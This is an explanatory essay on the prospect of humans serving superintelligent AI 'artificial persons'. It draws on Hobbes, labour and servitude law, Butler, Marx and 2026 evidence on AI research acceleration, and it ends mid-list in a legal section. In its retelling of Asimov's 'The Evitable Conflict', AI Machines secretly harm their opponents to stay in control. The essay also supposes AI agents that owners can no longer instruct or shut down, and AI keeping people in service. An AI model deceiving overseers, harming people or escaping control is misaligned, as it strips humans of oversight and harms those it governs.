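# Superintelligent AI and the Prospect of Humans Serving Artificial Persons

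## What does serving an artificial person mean?

In one of several futures that people discuss in connection with advanced artificial intelligence (AI), humans serve artificial persons. AI systems far more capable than people own property and run firms and governments, and humans work for them because they have no tolerable alternative. This differs from human extinction, which people also fear from such systems, because humans survive and somebody has a use for their work.

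The AI systems in question are superintelligences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word its usual meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, because it beats people only at chess. The definition does not require a body, feelings or a wish to rule. An AI agent, by contrast, is any AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, payments and code. An agent can be quite limited, and a superintelligence that only answered questions would not be an agent.

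Lawyers call a human being who holds rights and duties a natural person. An artificial person is a non-human entity that law or practice treats as an actor able to own, contract and sue. Companies are the everyday case, and AI systems might one day be another. If agents other than ordinary biological humans came to hold most economic and political power, the result would be a post-human order. Humans could still live in it, perhaps in large numbers. (Other writers use "posthuman" for enhanced people or for minds copied into software. The term "post-human order" concerns who holds power, whatever has or has not happened to the human body.)

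### From Hobbes's actor to the modern company

The phrase "artificial person" is much older than computers. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes explained it in the chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) titled *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*. He starts from the theatre, where the Latin *persona* meant an actor's mask. A natural person is someone whose words and actions count as his own, while a "feigned" or artificial person is someone whose words and actions represent another's, such as an attorney or a deputy.

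This actor acts for an author, who owns the deed. Hobbes defines authority as the right to do an act, and the author gives the actor this right by commission. Suppose an attorney signs a contract. If he stays within his commission, the contract binds the author as if the author had signed it. If he exceeds his commission, the author owes nothing, and anyone who dealt with the attorney without knowing his authority did so at his own risk. If the attorney invented his authority, he alone is bound.

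Hobbes used the same idea to explain how individuals form a state. A crowd becomes one person when a single representative acts for all of them with the consent of each. *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives* (2007) calls the chapter pivotal because it closes the part of *Leviathan* about man and prepares for the part about the commonwealth.

Hobbes also allowed people to represent things. An overseer can act in the name of a bridge, but a bridge cannot authorise anybody, so the overseer's authority has to come from the people who own or govern the bridge. His example closest to the present subject is the gods of the heathen, which "held possessions, and other goods and rights" through officers whom the state appointed. Hobbes considered an idol to be nothing, but it could still hold property because the officers had the state's authority.

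By the time the English jurist William Blackstone published his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–1769), "artificial person" meant the body that a representative acts for. Blackstone defined natural persons as those God made and artificial persons as those created by human laws, namely corporations. Once formed and named, he explained, a corporation acquires powers, rights, capacities and incapacities of its own. He listed perpetual succession first and called it the very purpose of incorporating. When members die, others take their places and the corporation continues. A modern company also has rights of its own. If it owns a warehouse, its shareholders own shares in the company, not the warehouse, and its manager's job confers ownership of neither.

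### A warehouse, an AI agent and a courier

Suppose a company owns a warehouse and pays a woman to deliver parcels from it. An AI agent runs the company. The agent takes the orders, plans her route each morning, pays her on Fridays and writes to her when a parcel goes missing.

Her employer is the company named on her contract. The AI agent owns nothing, and whether the law could let an AI system own the warehouse directly is a separate question. The agent's role is roughly that of Hobbes's overseer of a bridge, who acts for something that cannot act for itself, with authority given by other people. Labour law already covers workers who take orders from someone other than their employer. Under South Africa's *Code of Good Practice* on who counts as an employee, control is generally present when a worker must obey the employer or the employer's personnel, such as managers or supervisors.

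So making an AI agent the manager does not, by itself, give the courier an AI master. The larger change comes if the company's human owners can no longer instruct the agent, correct it or switch it off. They would still own the company legally, but in practice it would belong to the agent. A definition of artificial persons based on practice as well as law has to allow for that case.

### Four tests of service

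To serve someone is to do work that they direct, for their purposes, whether for pay or under compulsion. People have served companies and states for centuries. Four questions help to show whom a person serves and how freely.

One test of service is who directs the work. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, lists indicators of employment in its *Employment Relationship Recommendation, 2006 (No. 198)*. The first is work done on another party's instructions and under that party's control. The ILO also asks governments to go by the facts of the work and the pay, whatever the contract calls the arrangement, which is useful for people who get their jobs through an app. *Platform work and the employment relationship*, by De Stefano, Durri and colleagues, reviews national and supranational case law on such workers and judges the Recommendation a valuable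 guide. The courier easily passes this test because the agent picks her route.

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx describes an employer as someone who buys a worker's capacity to work and consumes it by setting the worker to a task. In his chapter on the labour process, this arrangement has two distinguishing features: the worker works under the capitalist's control, and the capitalist owns the product. A delivery leaves no object to own, but it earns a fee, which goes to the company.

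Whom a worker serves depends partly on whose purposes the work advances. The ILO's list includes a near equivalent, work "solely or mainly for the benefit of another person". A human employer whose purposes the work advances usually also benefits from it, but this may not be true of an AI agent. If human shareholders set the agent's goal and collect the profit, the courier serves the shareholders, and the agent is only a foreman. A society organized this way would have a few human owners of AI at the top, which is a grim prospect but differs from humans serving AI. If the agent pursues a goal that no human set or can change, the courier serves the agent's purposes. Her contract and wages could be identical in both cases, and she might have no way of finding out whom she serves.

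The law on forced labour is the best guide to whether the worker can leave. The ILO's 1930 convention defines forced labour as work done under the menace of a penalty and without a voluntary offer, and the ILO's *Revised draft guidelines concerning the measurement of forced labour* (2018) require both elements for a case to be counted in statistics. The European Labour Authority takes a voluntary offer to include the freedom to leave at any time, so someone can take a job gladly and later end up in forced labour. *Forced labour and human trafficking* (Andrees, 2008) explains that the definition covers all types of work, whatever the nature or legality of the employment relationship.

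A servant who is paid may still not be free to leave. The United Nations' 1956 *Supplementary Convention on the Abolition of Slavery* defines a serf as a tenant who must live and labour on another person's land and render service "whether for reward or not", and who is not free to change that status. Slavery is the more extreme condition, in which someone exercises the powers of ownership over a person.

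### Five outcomes

The tests separate five positions that a human being might hold in an economy full of capable AI systems.

| Position | Who directs the work | Who owns the product | Whose purposes it advances | Can the person leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid employee | The employer | The employer | Mainly the employer's | Yes, at a bearable cost |
| Bonded worker | The employer | The employer | Mainly the employer's | No, while the debt lasts |
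| Dependant | Nobody: there is no work | The provider | Not applicable | Only by giving up support |
| Owner | The owner, or managers acting for the owner | The owner | The owner's | Yes, by selling |
| Person of no economic use | Nobody: there is no work | Others | Not applicable | There is no job to leave |

A dependant lives on what someone else chooses to provide. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had something like this in mind in 2015 when he predicted that humans would become the robots' pampered pets, which he thought would be good for humans. Dependants are not servants, because nobody wants their work, though they can be badly trapped and their provider may rule them completely. When a person is of no economic use, nobody wants their work and nobody provides for them either. A human owner who held all the shares in the warehouse company and could replace its agent would have the AI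 working for her. A person can hold more than one of these positions. A courier with a few shares is an employee and, in a small way, an owner, though the shares protect her only if they pay enough to live on.

In the table, the paid employee and the bonded worker differ only in whether they can leave, so this determines whether the courier's employment has become servitude. On her first morning, she already works under direction for a company that keeps the fee and uses her work for its own ends. A stricter or vastly more intelligent agent would not change any of that.

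### How the courier could pass into servitude

Debt is one route into servitude. Suppose a worker earns 500 a week, needs 440 to live on, and borrows 6,000 from the company to buy a van, which leaves her 60 a week for repayment. If the loan carries a fixed charge of 10 a week, the debt shrinks by 50 a week and she clears it in 120 weeks, so she is an employee with a loan. Now suppose the contract lets the agent set the charge. At 60 a week the debt stays at 6,000, and at 70 it grows by 10 a week however hard she works.

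That is almost bonded labour. The ILO guidelines require three elements: an advance, a loan or excessive fees; a financial penalty, such as underpayment or repayment terms not specified at the outset; and some form of coercion until the worker has repaid. The open-ended charge is the penalty. The agent would be coercing her if it kept her residence permit or withheld wages she had already earned, both of which the ILO lists as means of coercion. An agent that controlled the payroll could withhold wages without having a body or employing guards.

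If the company also owned her flat, and law, custom or an agreement bound her to live there and work for the company with no freedom to change her position, she would be close to a serf as the 1956 convention defines the term.

In the hardest case, no one threatens her, but every other employer in the region has closed or now runs on the same kind of agent, and she has no savings or public income. She can resign at any time, and can even move to the warehouse next door, where a similar agent will plan her route, but she cannot stop working for companies of this kind and still afford food.

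Existing law is hard to apply to her situation. *Domestic servitude* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights' summary of its case law, defines servitude as an obligation to provide services that is imposed by coercion. legalblog.ie's *Forced Labour* describes a case in which a man risked losing pay or even his job if he refused to work outside his normal hours, and the court held that this was not the threat of a "penalty". The ILO guidelines, by contrast, include threats of dismissal among the ways of abusing a worker's vulnerability. Neither approach directly addresses a worker whom nobody has threatened.

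The fear about superintelligent AI needs a broader notion: servitude is service that the worker cannot refuse or leave at a bearable cost. On this definition the courier in the last case is in servitude, even if no one intended it. There is a price for the breadth. A labourer in a poor town with a single employer may meet the definition today, and someone who finds that too loose can insist on coercion, in which case the fear becomes narrower and requires an AI that actively holds people in place. (Whether it would be wrong to live under a master who could interfere at will but never did so is a further question, and a moral one.)

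### The four conditions

For a whole society to end up where the courier does, four things would have to hold together.

The first requirement is capability. An ordinary AI agent might manage one warehouse, but to run most firms and governments without people, AI systems would have to be better than people at nearly everything the work involves. The second is standing, meaning that AI systems can hold property and make binding contracts, either in their own right or through companies they control in practice. Without standing, even the most capable system is someone's property, and the courier serves its owner.

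The AI must also have a use for human labour. If it can build a cheaper machine for every task, it has no reason to employ a courier, let alone trap one, and she becomes a dependant or a person of no economic use. The last condition is that she cannot leave. If she can refuse the work and live decently by other means, she remains an employee.

The feared outcome requires all four conditions, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. Simply multiplying four separate estimates would be a mistake, because the conditions affect one another. For instance, a more capable AI might obtain standing more easily but have less work for a courier.

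## Have people served artificial persons before?

People worried about serving machines long before any machine could give orders. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, under the name Cellarius. Butler, at least half joking, applied the theory in Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, which had appeared less than four years earlier, to levers, watches and steam engines.

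### Butler's machines and the people who tend them

In Butler's account, people copy the machines that serve them best, which improves machines much faster than natural selection improves animals. But machines cannot feed, repair or reproduce themselves, so people have to do it for them, and as machines multiply, "more men are daily bound down as slaves to tend them". Eventually humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

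None of this requires the machines to be hostile. Butler even expected them to treat people kindly, because they would depend on people much as people depend on livestock. He thought this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce on their own, and he pointed out that machines already helped to make other machines and that people had every reason to have them do more of it.

In his preface to *Erewhon* (1872), Butler recalled rewriting and enlarging the letter in 1865. It then became part of the novel, in which a traveller visits a country that has destroyed its machinery and translates the treatise that persuaded its people to do so. The argument about kind treatment returns in the chapter *The Machines*, but the treatise's writer attributes it to complacent people whom he despises. They expect bondage to arrive "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches", and they see no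 cause for anxiety while man remains "in any way profitable to the machines", but they offer no reason to think he will remain so.

The treatise also explains why people could not simply stop. Steam power had allowed the population to grow. If people suddenly gave it up, they would be in the position of a population that had doubled overnight with no extra food. So the cost of leaving rises with every generation that relies on the machines, although nobody has locked a door. (The treatise's author wants to destroy three centuries of inventions anyway, and regards this as a compromise.)

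The author's best example is an engine driver. In practice the driver stops the train only at stations that other people have chosen or when something blocks the line, although he seems free in a way that his engine is not because he can stop whenever he pleases. He obeys because his masters supply food and warmth, and the engine runs on roughly the same things. The author then turns to "those who drive the driver", but Butler's narrator omits this argument as too obscure.

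### The owner behind the machine

In the chapter of *Capital* (1867) on machinery, Karl Marx described much the same reversal as Butler. In handicrafts, the worker uses a tool, but "in the factory, the machine makes use of him", because he has to follow its movements. But Marx saw the worker's helpless dependence on the factory as dependence on the capitalist who owns it.

According to Marx, the capitalist aims to shorten the part of the day in which workers produce the value of their own wages and lengthen the part in which they work unpaid for the employer. Suppose a spinner works twelve hours, six of which cover her wages. If machinery makes the things she lives on cheaper, four hours may be enough to cover her wages, leaving her employer eight unpaid hours instead of six. The machine sets the pace of her work but doesn't benefit from it.

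Marx is more convincing than Butler here, because a steam engine has no purposes for anyone to serve. A stoker who feeds it coal is working for the railway company that collects the fares. One of Butler's own characters comes close to this view in a reply to the treatise. He regards machines as detached human limbs, describes a train as an enormous foot that five hundred people can own at once, and adds that only millionaires have the full set of limbs.

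Butler did see that machines would have to stop relying on human senses. In the chapter *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise's author observes that when one engine whistles and another gets out of the way, it does so because a human driver hears the warning. He imagines a day when machines will no longer need the driver's ears.

### Companies and states as artificial agents

The owner of a Victorian engine was often a company, and so an artificial person. The political theorist David Runciman, in *The Handover* (2023), argues that states and companies are themselves superhuman machines, which people have been building since the seventeenth century. He starts from the opening of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes compares the state to an automaton that moves by springs and wheels like a watch. Hobbes calls the state an "Artificiall Man", and its parts are living people.

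Runciman finds these organisations machine-like because they keep working no matter who fills the posts. Hobbes wanted a state that even a fool could run. People can also copy the design from place to place, which is how Runciman explains why Denmark and South Korea are both prosperous despite having little else in common. He calls the resulting transformation of human life the "First Singularity", borrowing the futurists' word for the point when technology changes what it is to be human.

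Such organisations can use human strength without giving the workers any say. Runciman's examples include the slaves who built the pyramids and the migrant workers who built stadiums in Qatar for the 2022 World Cup. He thinks the stadium workers were treated more like construction materials than like participants in a shared enterprise, though he does not call them slaves in the classical sense.

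Whether an organisation can have aims of its own is harder to settle. In his December 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross called companies "very old, very slow" AIs and argued that they do have such aims. A company's stated aim may be to make cars or beer or to sell life insurance, but it has to bring in revenue, or it will go bust or a larger company will buy it. Staff come and go like cells in a body, and the company keeps people only as long as they do their jobs more efficiently than software could. Even a chief executive can lose the job by damaging the company. The need for revenue outlasts all of them, so it makes some sense to say that the aim belongs to the company.

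Ted Chiang (2017), also a science-fiction writer, made a similar comparison for a different reason in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He was responding to Elon Musk's story of an AI that sets out to pick strawberries and ends up threatening civilisation. Chiang argued that machines that pursue a goal without insight into what they are doing already exist, and "we just call them corporations". He suspected that technology executives feared superintelligence because they had imagined it as being like their own businesses.

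Some critics doubt that the artificial person is ever really in charge. A reviewer of Runciman's book in the *New Statesman* (2023) objected that the state was never as independent as he claims, since it served a particular class and secured cheap labour by force. This is close to Marx's point about the factory. If the reviewer is right, people who appeared to serve a state or a company were serving other people through it. That seems largely correct for colonial conquest, but it fits less well where a company has thousands of small shareholders, each of whom gains from its pursuit of revenue and none of whom could stop it.

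Another weakness of Chiang's argument is that a likeness between companies and AI is not evidence that superintelligence will never arrive. The 2018 Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* compares the argument to saying that, because stars resemble fusion power plants, nobody will ever build one. The likeness is also not evidence that people who have coped with companies would cope with a superintelligence.

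### People inside the machine can refuse

Companies have so far acted mostly through people. Suppose the warehouse company from the earlier example has human managers, and its board decides to withhold wages that the couriers have already earned. A manager has to pass on the order, and a payroll clerk has to carry it out. Either could refuse or leak the plan to a newspaper. The couriers could strike, and the shareholders could vote the board out.

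If an AI agent replaces the manager and the clerk, nobody is left in the office to refuse orders or leak information. If the shareholders can no longer instruct the agent, their votes have no effect. The couriers can still strike, but only while the company needs them.

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, abruptly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023), a conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis recorded shortly afterwards, Runciman said it was "a bit like him being fired by Chat GPT". A majority of the six-member board was enough to remove the most famous man in the industry. Then most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman had his job back. A company staffed by AI agents could have had the same board and the same rules, but there would have been no threat from the staff to check the board's decision.

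This check is limited, because most people in large organisations do as they are told most of the time, for reasons similar to those of Butler's engine driver. Clerks kept the accounts of slave plantations, and soldiers carried out colonial massacres. Refusal still matters because it is always possible and those in charge cannot be sure when it will happen.

Some organisations would like to remove the possibility that the people who serve them will refuse. Runciman's example is nuclear deterrence, which he describes as a game of chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses, so a driver who visibly cannot swerve has the advantage. A state can gain the same advantage by having a robot press the button, because a robot "won't have qualms". A rival would see possible human refusal as a weakness, so governments have a motive to remove the people who might refuse.

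AI agents might also refuse orders if their developers trained them to. But ten thousand agents may all be copies of one model, without the varied upbringings and consciences of as many employees. If one copy would obey a cruel order, the rest probably would too.

Companies and states are also less intelligent than a superintelligence would be. Hobbes thought groups tended to be more stupid than their members, and Runciman accepts that the state as Hobbes conceived it is no smarter than the people in it. Workers have understood their employers well enough to organise against them, and legislators have understood companies well enough to regulate them. Both would be slower than a superintelligence. Runciman writes that states and companies have not yet entirely escaped their human make-up, but that thinking machines may change this.

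### Two stories about losing the power to refuse

Fiction is no evidence about the future, but two stories describe in some detail how people could lose the ability to refuse.

In Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003), a fast-food restaurant installs software that tells its minimum-wage staff what to do, minute by minute, through headsets. Workers who only have to follow instructions are easy to replace, and they can no longer hope to become managers because the software does that job. The system spreads through the service industry, and as robots improve, most people lose their jobs. The narrator ends up in cheap government housing, where he is fed and safe but has little hope of getting out. He escapes only because his father had bought shares in a project in Australia that gives everyone part of what automation produces.

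In *Manna*, software directs the work, but for the purposes of a wealthy few. The workers serve it only until the work can be done without them, and then they become dependants. The narrator escapes as, in effect, an owner. Companies already use software to manage some of their workers. Such an arrangement has a further appeal to real owners because, as Chiang observed in *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* (excerpted in jmason.ie, 2023), a company can evade responsibility by claiming only to follow "the algorithm", even though the company commissioned it.

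In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great computers called the Machines manage the world economy in 2052, one for each region. Small errors begin to harm people connected with a movement that opposes the Machines, and the political leader of the world suspects the movement of sabotage. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, works out that the Machines are making the errors deliberately. Their most basic rule forbids them to harm a human being, and they have extended it to humanity as a whole. They judge that humanity needs them, so they slightly harm selected opponents to stay in control, and they hide this because people would resist if they knew.

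Nobody in Asimov's story is poor or overworked, and the Machines act for what they judge to be the good of humans. They serve people by the test of purposes. Yet people cannot remove them, and most don't know there is anything to refuse, whereas a bonded worker knows about the debt. Calvin is untroubled because she believes economic and natural forces beyond human control had always decided humanity's future.

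People have served artificial persons in a limited sense, since they have worked for companies and states for centuries, often with no real choice. But humans did the thinking in those organisations, which also relied on people who might one day refuse. History has no example of people serving a non-human mind with purposes of its own, so there is no historical evidence of whether the old ways of resisting an employer would work against one.

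## How near is superintelligence?

The main reason to expect superintelligence soon is that AI systems may take over the work of improving AI. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of this argument in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later idea of a singularity to this paper.

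### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could, and its successor could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

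These steps show at most that improvement would continue. An explosion requires it to speed up as well, so each improvement must make the next one easier to reach. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design its successor. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, the next steps take six months and then three, and the endless series fits into two years. But designers usually find the easy improvements first. If each step instead takes 50% longer than the last, the intervals are 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though every machine is cleverer than its maker.

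### When improvement feeds on itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this premise into an inequality. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Their condition needs three numbers:

- *a* is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when efficiency rises by 1%, leaving aside any help from better AI. It is low when ideas get harder to find.
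- *b* is the percentage gain in AI capability from 1% more efficiency.
- *c* is the percentage gain in the rate of new improvements from 1% more capability.

Progress accelerates without extra staff or computing power if *a* + *b* × *c* is greater than 1. With made-up values of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, the total is 0.8 and progress fades. If AI starts doing more of the research and *c* rises to 1, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *a* alone has been well below 1, so the case for an explosion depends on AI's contribution.

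Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that one more point on a common index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at about 9%. So the loop was not strong enough in September 2026, but they think it has been getting stronger.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give an estimate more favourable to Good by considering what would happen once AI did all the research. Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, was written partly by staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. It uses a quantity called the returns to research effort. When this is above 1, the growth of the AI workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of the work. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If returns stayed that high and nothing else got in the way,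 progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

Limits on computing power and the time needed for training may well get in the way of an intelligence explosion. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on expensive chips, and Chan and colleagues accept that better software alone could not produce an explosion if those experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow. Nobody knows whether they do. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, however clever its designers are.

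Even such an explosion would not necessarily produce an AI that could run most firms and governments. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI software, from the broad ones that most valuable work requires. An AI could improve very quickly at writing training code and still manage a port poorly.

### What today's systems can do

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164. Both companies have since released newer models, and the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are tied on the index.

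The index is useful for comparing models and seeing how fast they improve, but no score on it marks the point where AI exceeds people in general. Epoch also tested six models on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. Tasks from one small research institute are a narrow sample of human work, but a superintelligence should be able to do them easily.

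METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects an AI agent to succeed half the time. An agent with a 16-hour horizon might finish a 16-hour task in minutes, but it would fail about half the time. METR used over a hundred software tasks, so the time horizon is little evidence of how well an agent would do at nursing or diplomacy.

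The horizon had been doubling about every four months, and in spring 2026 the best models reached the top of the scale. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), said that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The failure at designing evaluations matters most for Good's premise, because improving AI involves deciding what is worth testing.

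### AI research inside the laboratories

The companies that build AI provide the most direct evidence of how near superintelligence is. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate at completing research tasks on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

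OpenAI's researchers value these agents. In October, the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices, and researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. But opinions like these are weak evidence of how much faster research is going. In May, METR criticised an Anthropic risk report for drawing conclusions from a small staff survey, and pointed out that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated.

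Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the main result was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that AI's growing part in the research could account for about 80% of the acceleration.

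This is the best public evidence that the loop Good described has begun, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which released richer data, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure.

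In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he had thought, because it is already better at it and is improving faster. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop AI from helping much, but the shortage could still limit progress later, and he considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

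### The case for doubt

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did. Developers have to turn a new method into a usable product, and then organisations have to rearrange their work around it, which takes especially long where mistakes are dangerous. They also reject the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale, because they say what people can do depends on their tools, which will include AI.

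The argument from slow adoption is strong for hospitals and courts but weaker for AI laboratories, which can start using a new model to develop its successor almost immediately. So AI could advance very quickly in a few laboratories while most of the economy stayed much the same, at least for a time.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. They learn largely by predicting text, which he believes teaches them too little about the physical world. If he is right, faster research on language models might only reveal their limits sooner.

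Recent work in mathematics has weakened the idea that such models cannot reason deeply. On 21 November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Claude. Mathematicians were still examining the proof two days later (Raj 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). By 26 November Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, was treating it as established. He reported that Anthropic had cut the version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Still, mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof, though not a foreign policy, so a model can practise mathematics on its own and find out at once whether it succeeded.

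In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam criticises forecasts based on benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a machine can grade, whereas real work is messy. He found that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete at least 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict, and that the gap was widening. This is a good reason not to predict arrival dates from a chart, but it doesn't show that progress has stalled, since success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

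Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, found no sustained twofold speed-up of the company's research. Mowshowitz says the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's later figure is higher, but 1.5 is well within its range, so a sceptic can accept METR's report and still think the speed-up is modest.

### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, according to SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that tracks such predictions. Current forecasts vary widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, told readers in November that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. METR's Ajeya Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones, which collected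 these statements, reports that most people in the same circle expect the extreme dangers in a few years, not months.

Other near dates are for AI that falls short of superintelligence. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, and The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI aims to build a fully automated researcher by March 2028. Superintelligence would follow soon after only if Good's premise holds.

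In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record at prediction, said 2047. The institute defined AGI as an AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a demanding test but easier to pass than Bostrom's. However, the experts answered before METR's report, and the institute thinks recent results show that its median expert substantially underestimated progress.

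Forecasts of late dates therefore seem too confident to justify dismissing the subject. On the public evidence, AI may well do most AI research within a few years. A forecast of superintelligence by 2027 also depends on the assumption that the resulting feedback would be strong enough to make AI superior in virtually every domain, which no public data yet show.

### A looser meaning of "superintelligence"

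Some people who say superintelligence is here, or nearly here, mean something weaker than Bostrom did. Elon Musk credited the Riemann proof to "super intelligence", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). The same article quotes Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, on the "SI Accords" that Meta's peers have signed. President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It is a voluntary agreement about internal controls and outside auditors at companies whose systems don't meet Bostrom's definition.

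Wang argues that models now lack only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", not intelligence. Those are large gaps, because an AI that can prove a famous theorem but doesn't know how to run a warehouse has not surpassed people at running warehouses.

Claims about AGI need similar care. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on GPT-6 Astra as the first AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle worlds. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's supporting software but 62.7% with the test's neutral software. The test's organisers said that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

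### What weaker agents could already change

Much of the fear about serving artificial persons does not depend on superintelligence. The law could in principle let a limited AI agent own property, as companies do, and directing a courier takes little more than planning routes and sending messages. People could also lose influence gradually if firms and ministries replaced them with systems that were merely cheaper and good enough. A master's intelligence also doesn't determine whether it is wrong to live under its unchecked power.

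Full superintelligence matters most for whether humans would still have useful work, since weaker systems would leave some tasks for people. It also matters for whether an AI could keep a whole population in service against resistance from states and armies, although an AI far ahead only in hacking, weapons and persuasion might manage this. For humans to live as owners in an economy of artificial minds, AI would have to do most of the work well and cheaply, but would not have to surpass the best human in every field.

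## Can an AI own property and employ people in law?

An AI system cannot own a warehouse today because the system is itself legally property. But a company can own one, and an AI system can run the company. The legal debate is mostly about how far people can take that arrangement and whether any human must keep a say in it.

### What legal personality gives an entity

Legal personality lets an artificial person, such as a company, own property, employ people and go to court. It also keeps the company's debts separate from those of its owners. If the warehouse company owes 1 million and has only 200,000, its creditors share the 200,000, and the shareholders lose their investment but keep their homes.

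Lawmakers grant legal personality for two different reasons, one of which is moral. A newborn baby cannot sign a contract or instruct a lawyer, but the law treats the baby as a person because babies matter for their own sake. Someone who thought an AI system could suffer might argue for its legal personality in the same way. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* extends the argument to AI systems that cannot yet suffer. Some people want embryos to be legal persons because of what they may become, and by that logic an AI system that may come to share human characteristics would qualify too.

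The other reason is convenience. Nobody thinks a company matters for its own sake, but its personality lets a supplier deal with one party instead of a thousand shareholders. Indian courts have long treated Hindu deities as owners of temple property, which human managers look after, much like the heathen gods in Hobbes. An AI system could acquire personality on this ground without having any feelings at all. (Whether lawmakers should grant it is a separate question.)

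### A company with no members

In articles published from 2014 onwards, the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that an AI system could get the use of these powers without any new law. His route goes through the limited liability company (LLC), an American type of company whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules themselves in an operating agreement. It has four steps:

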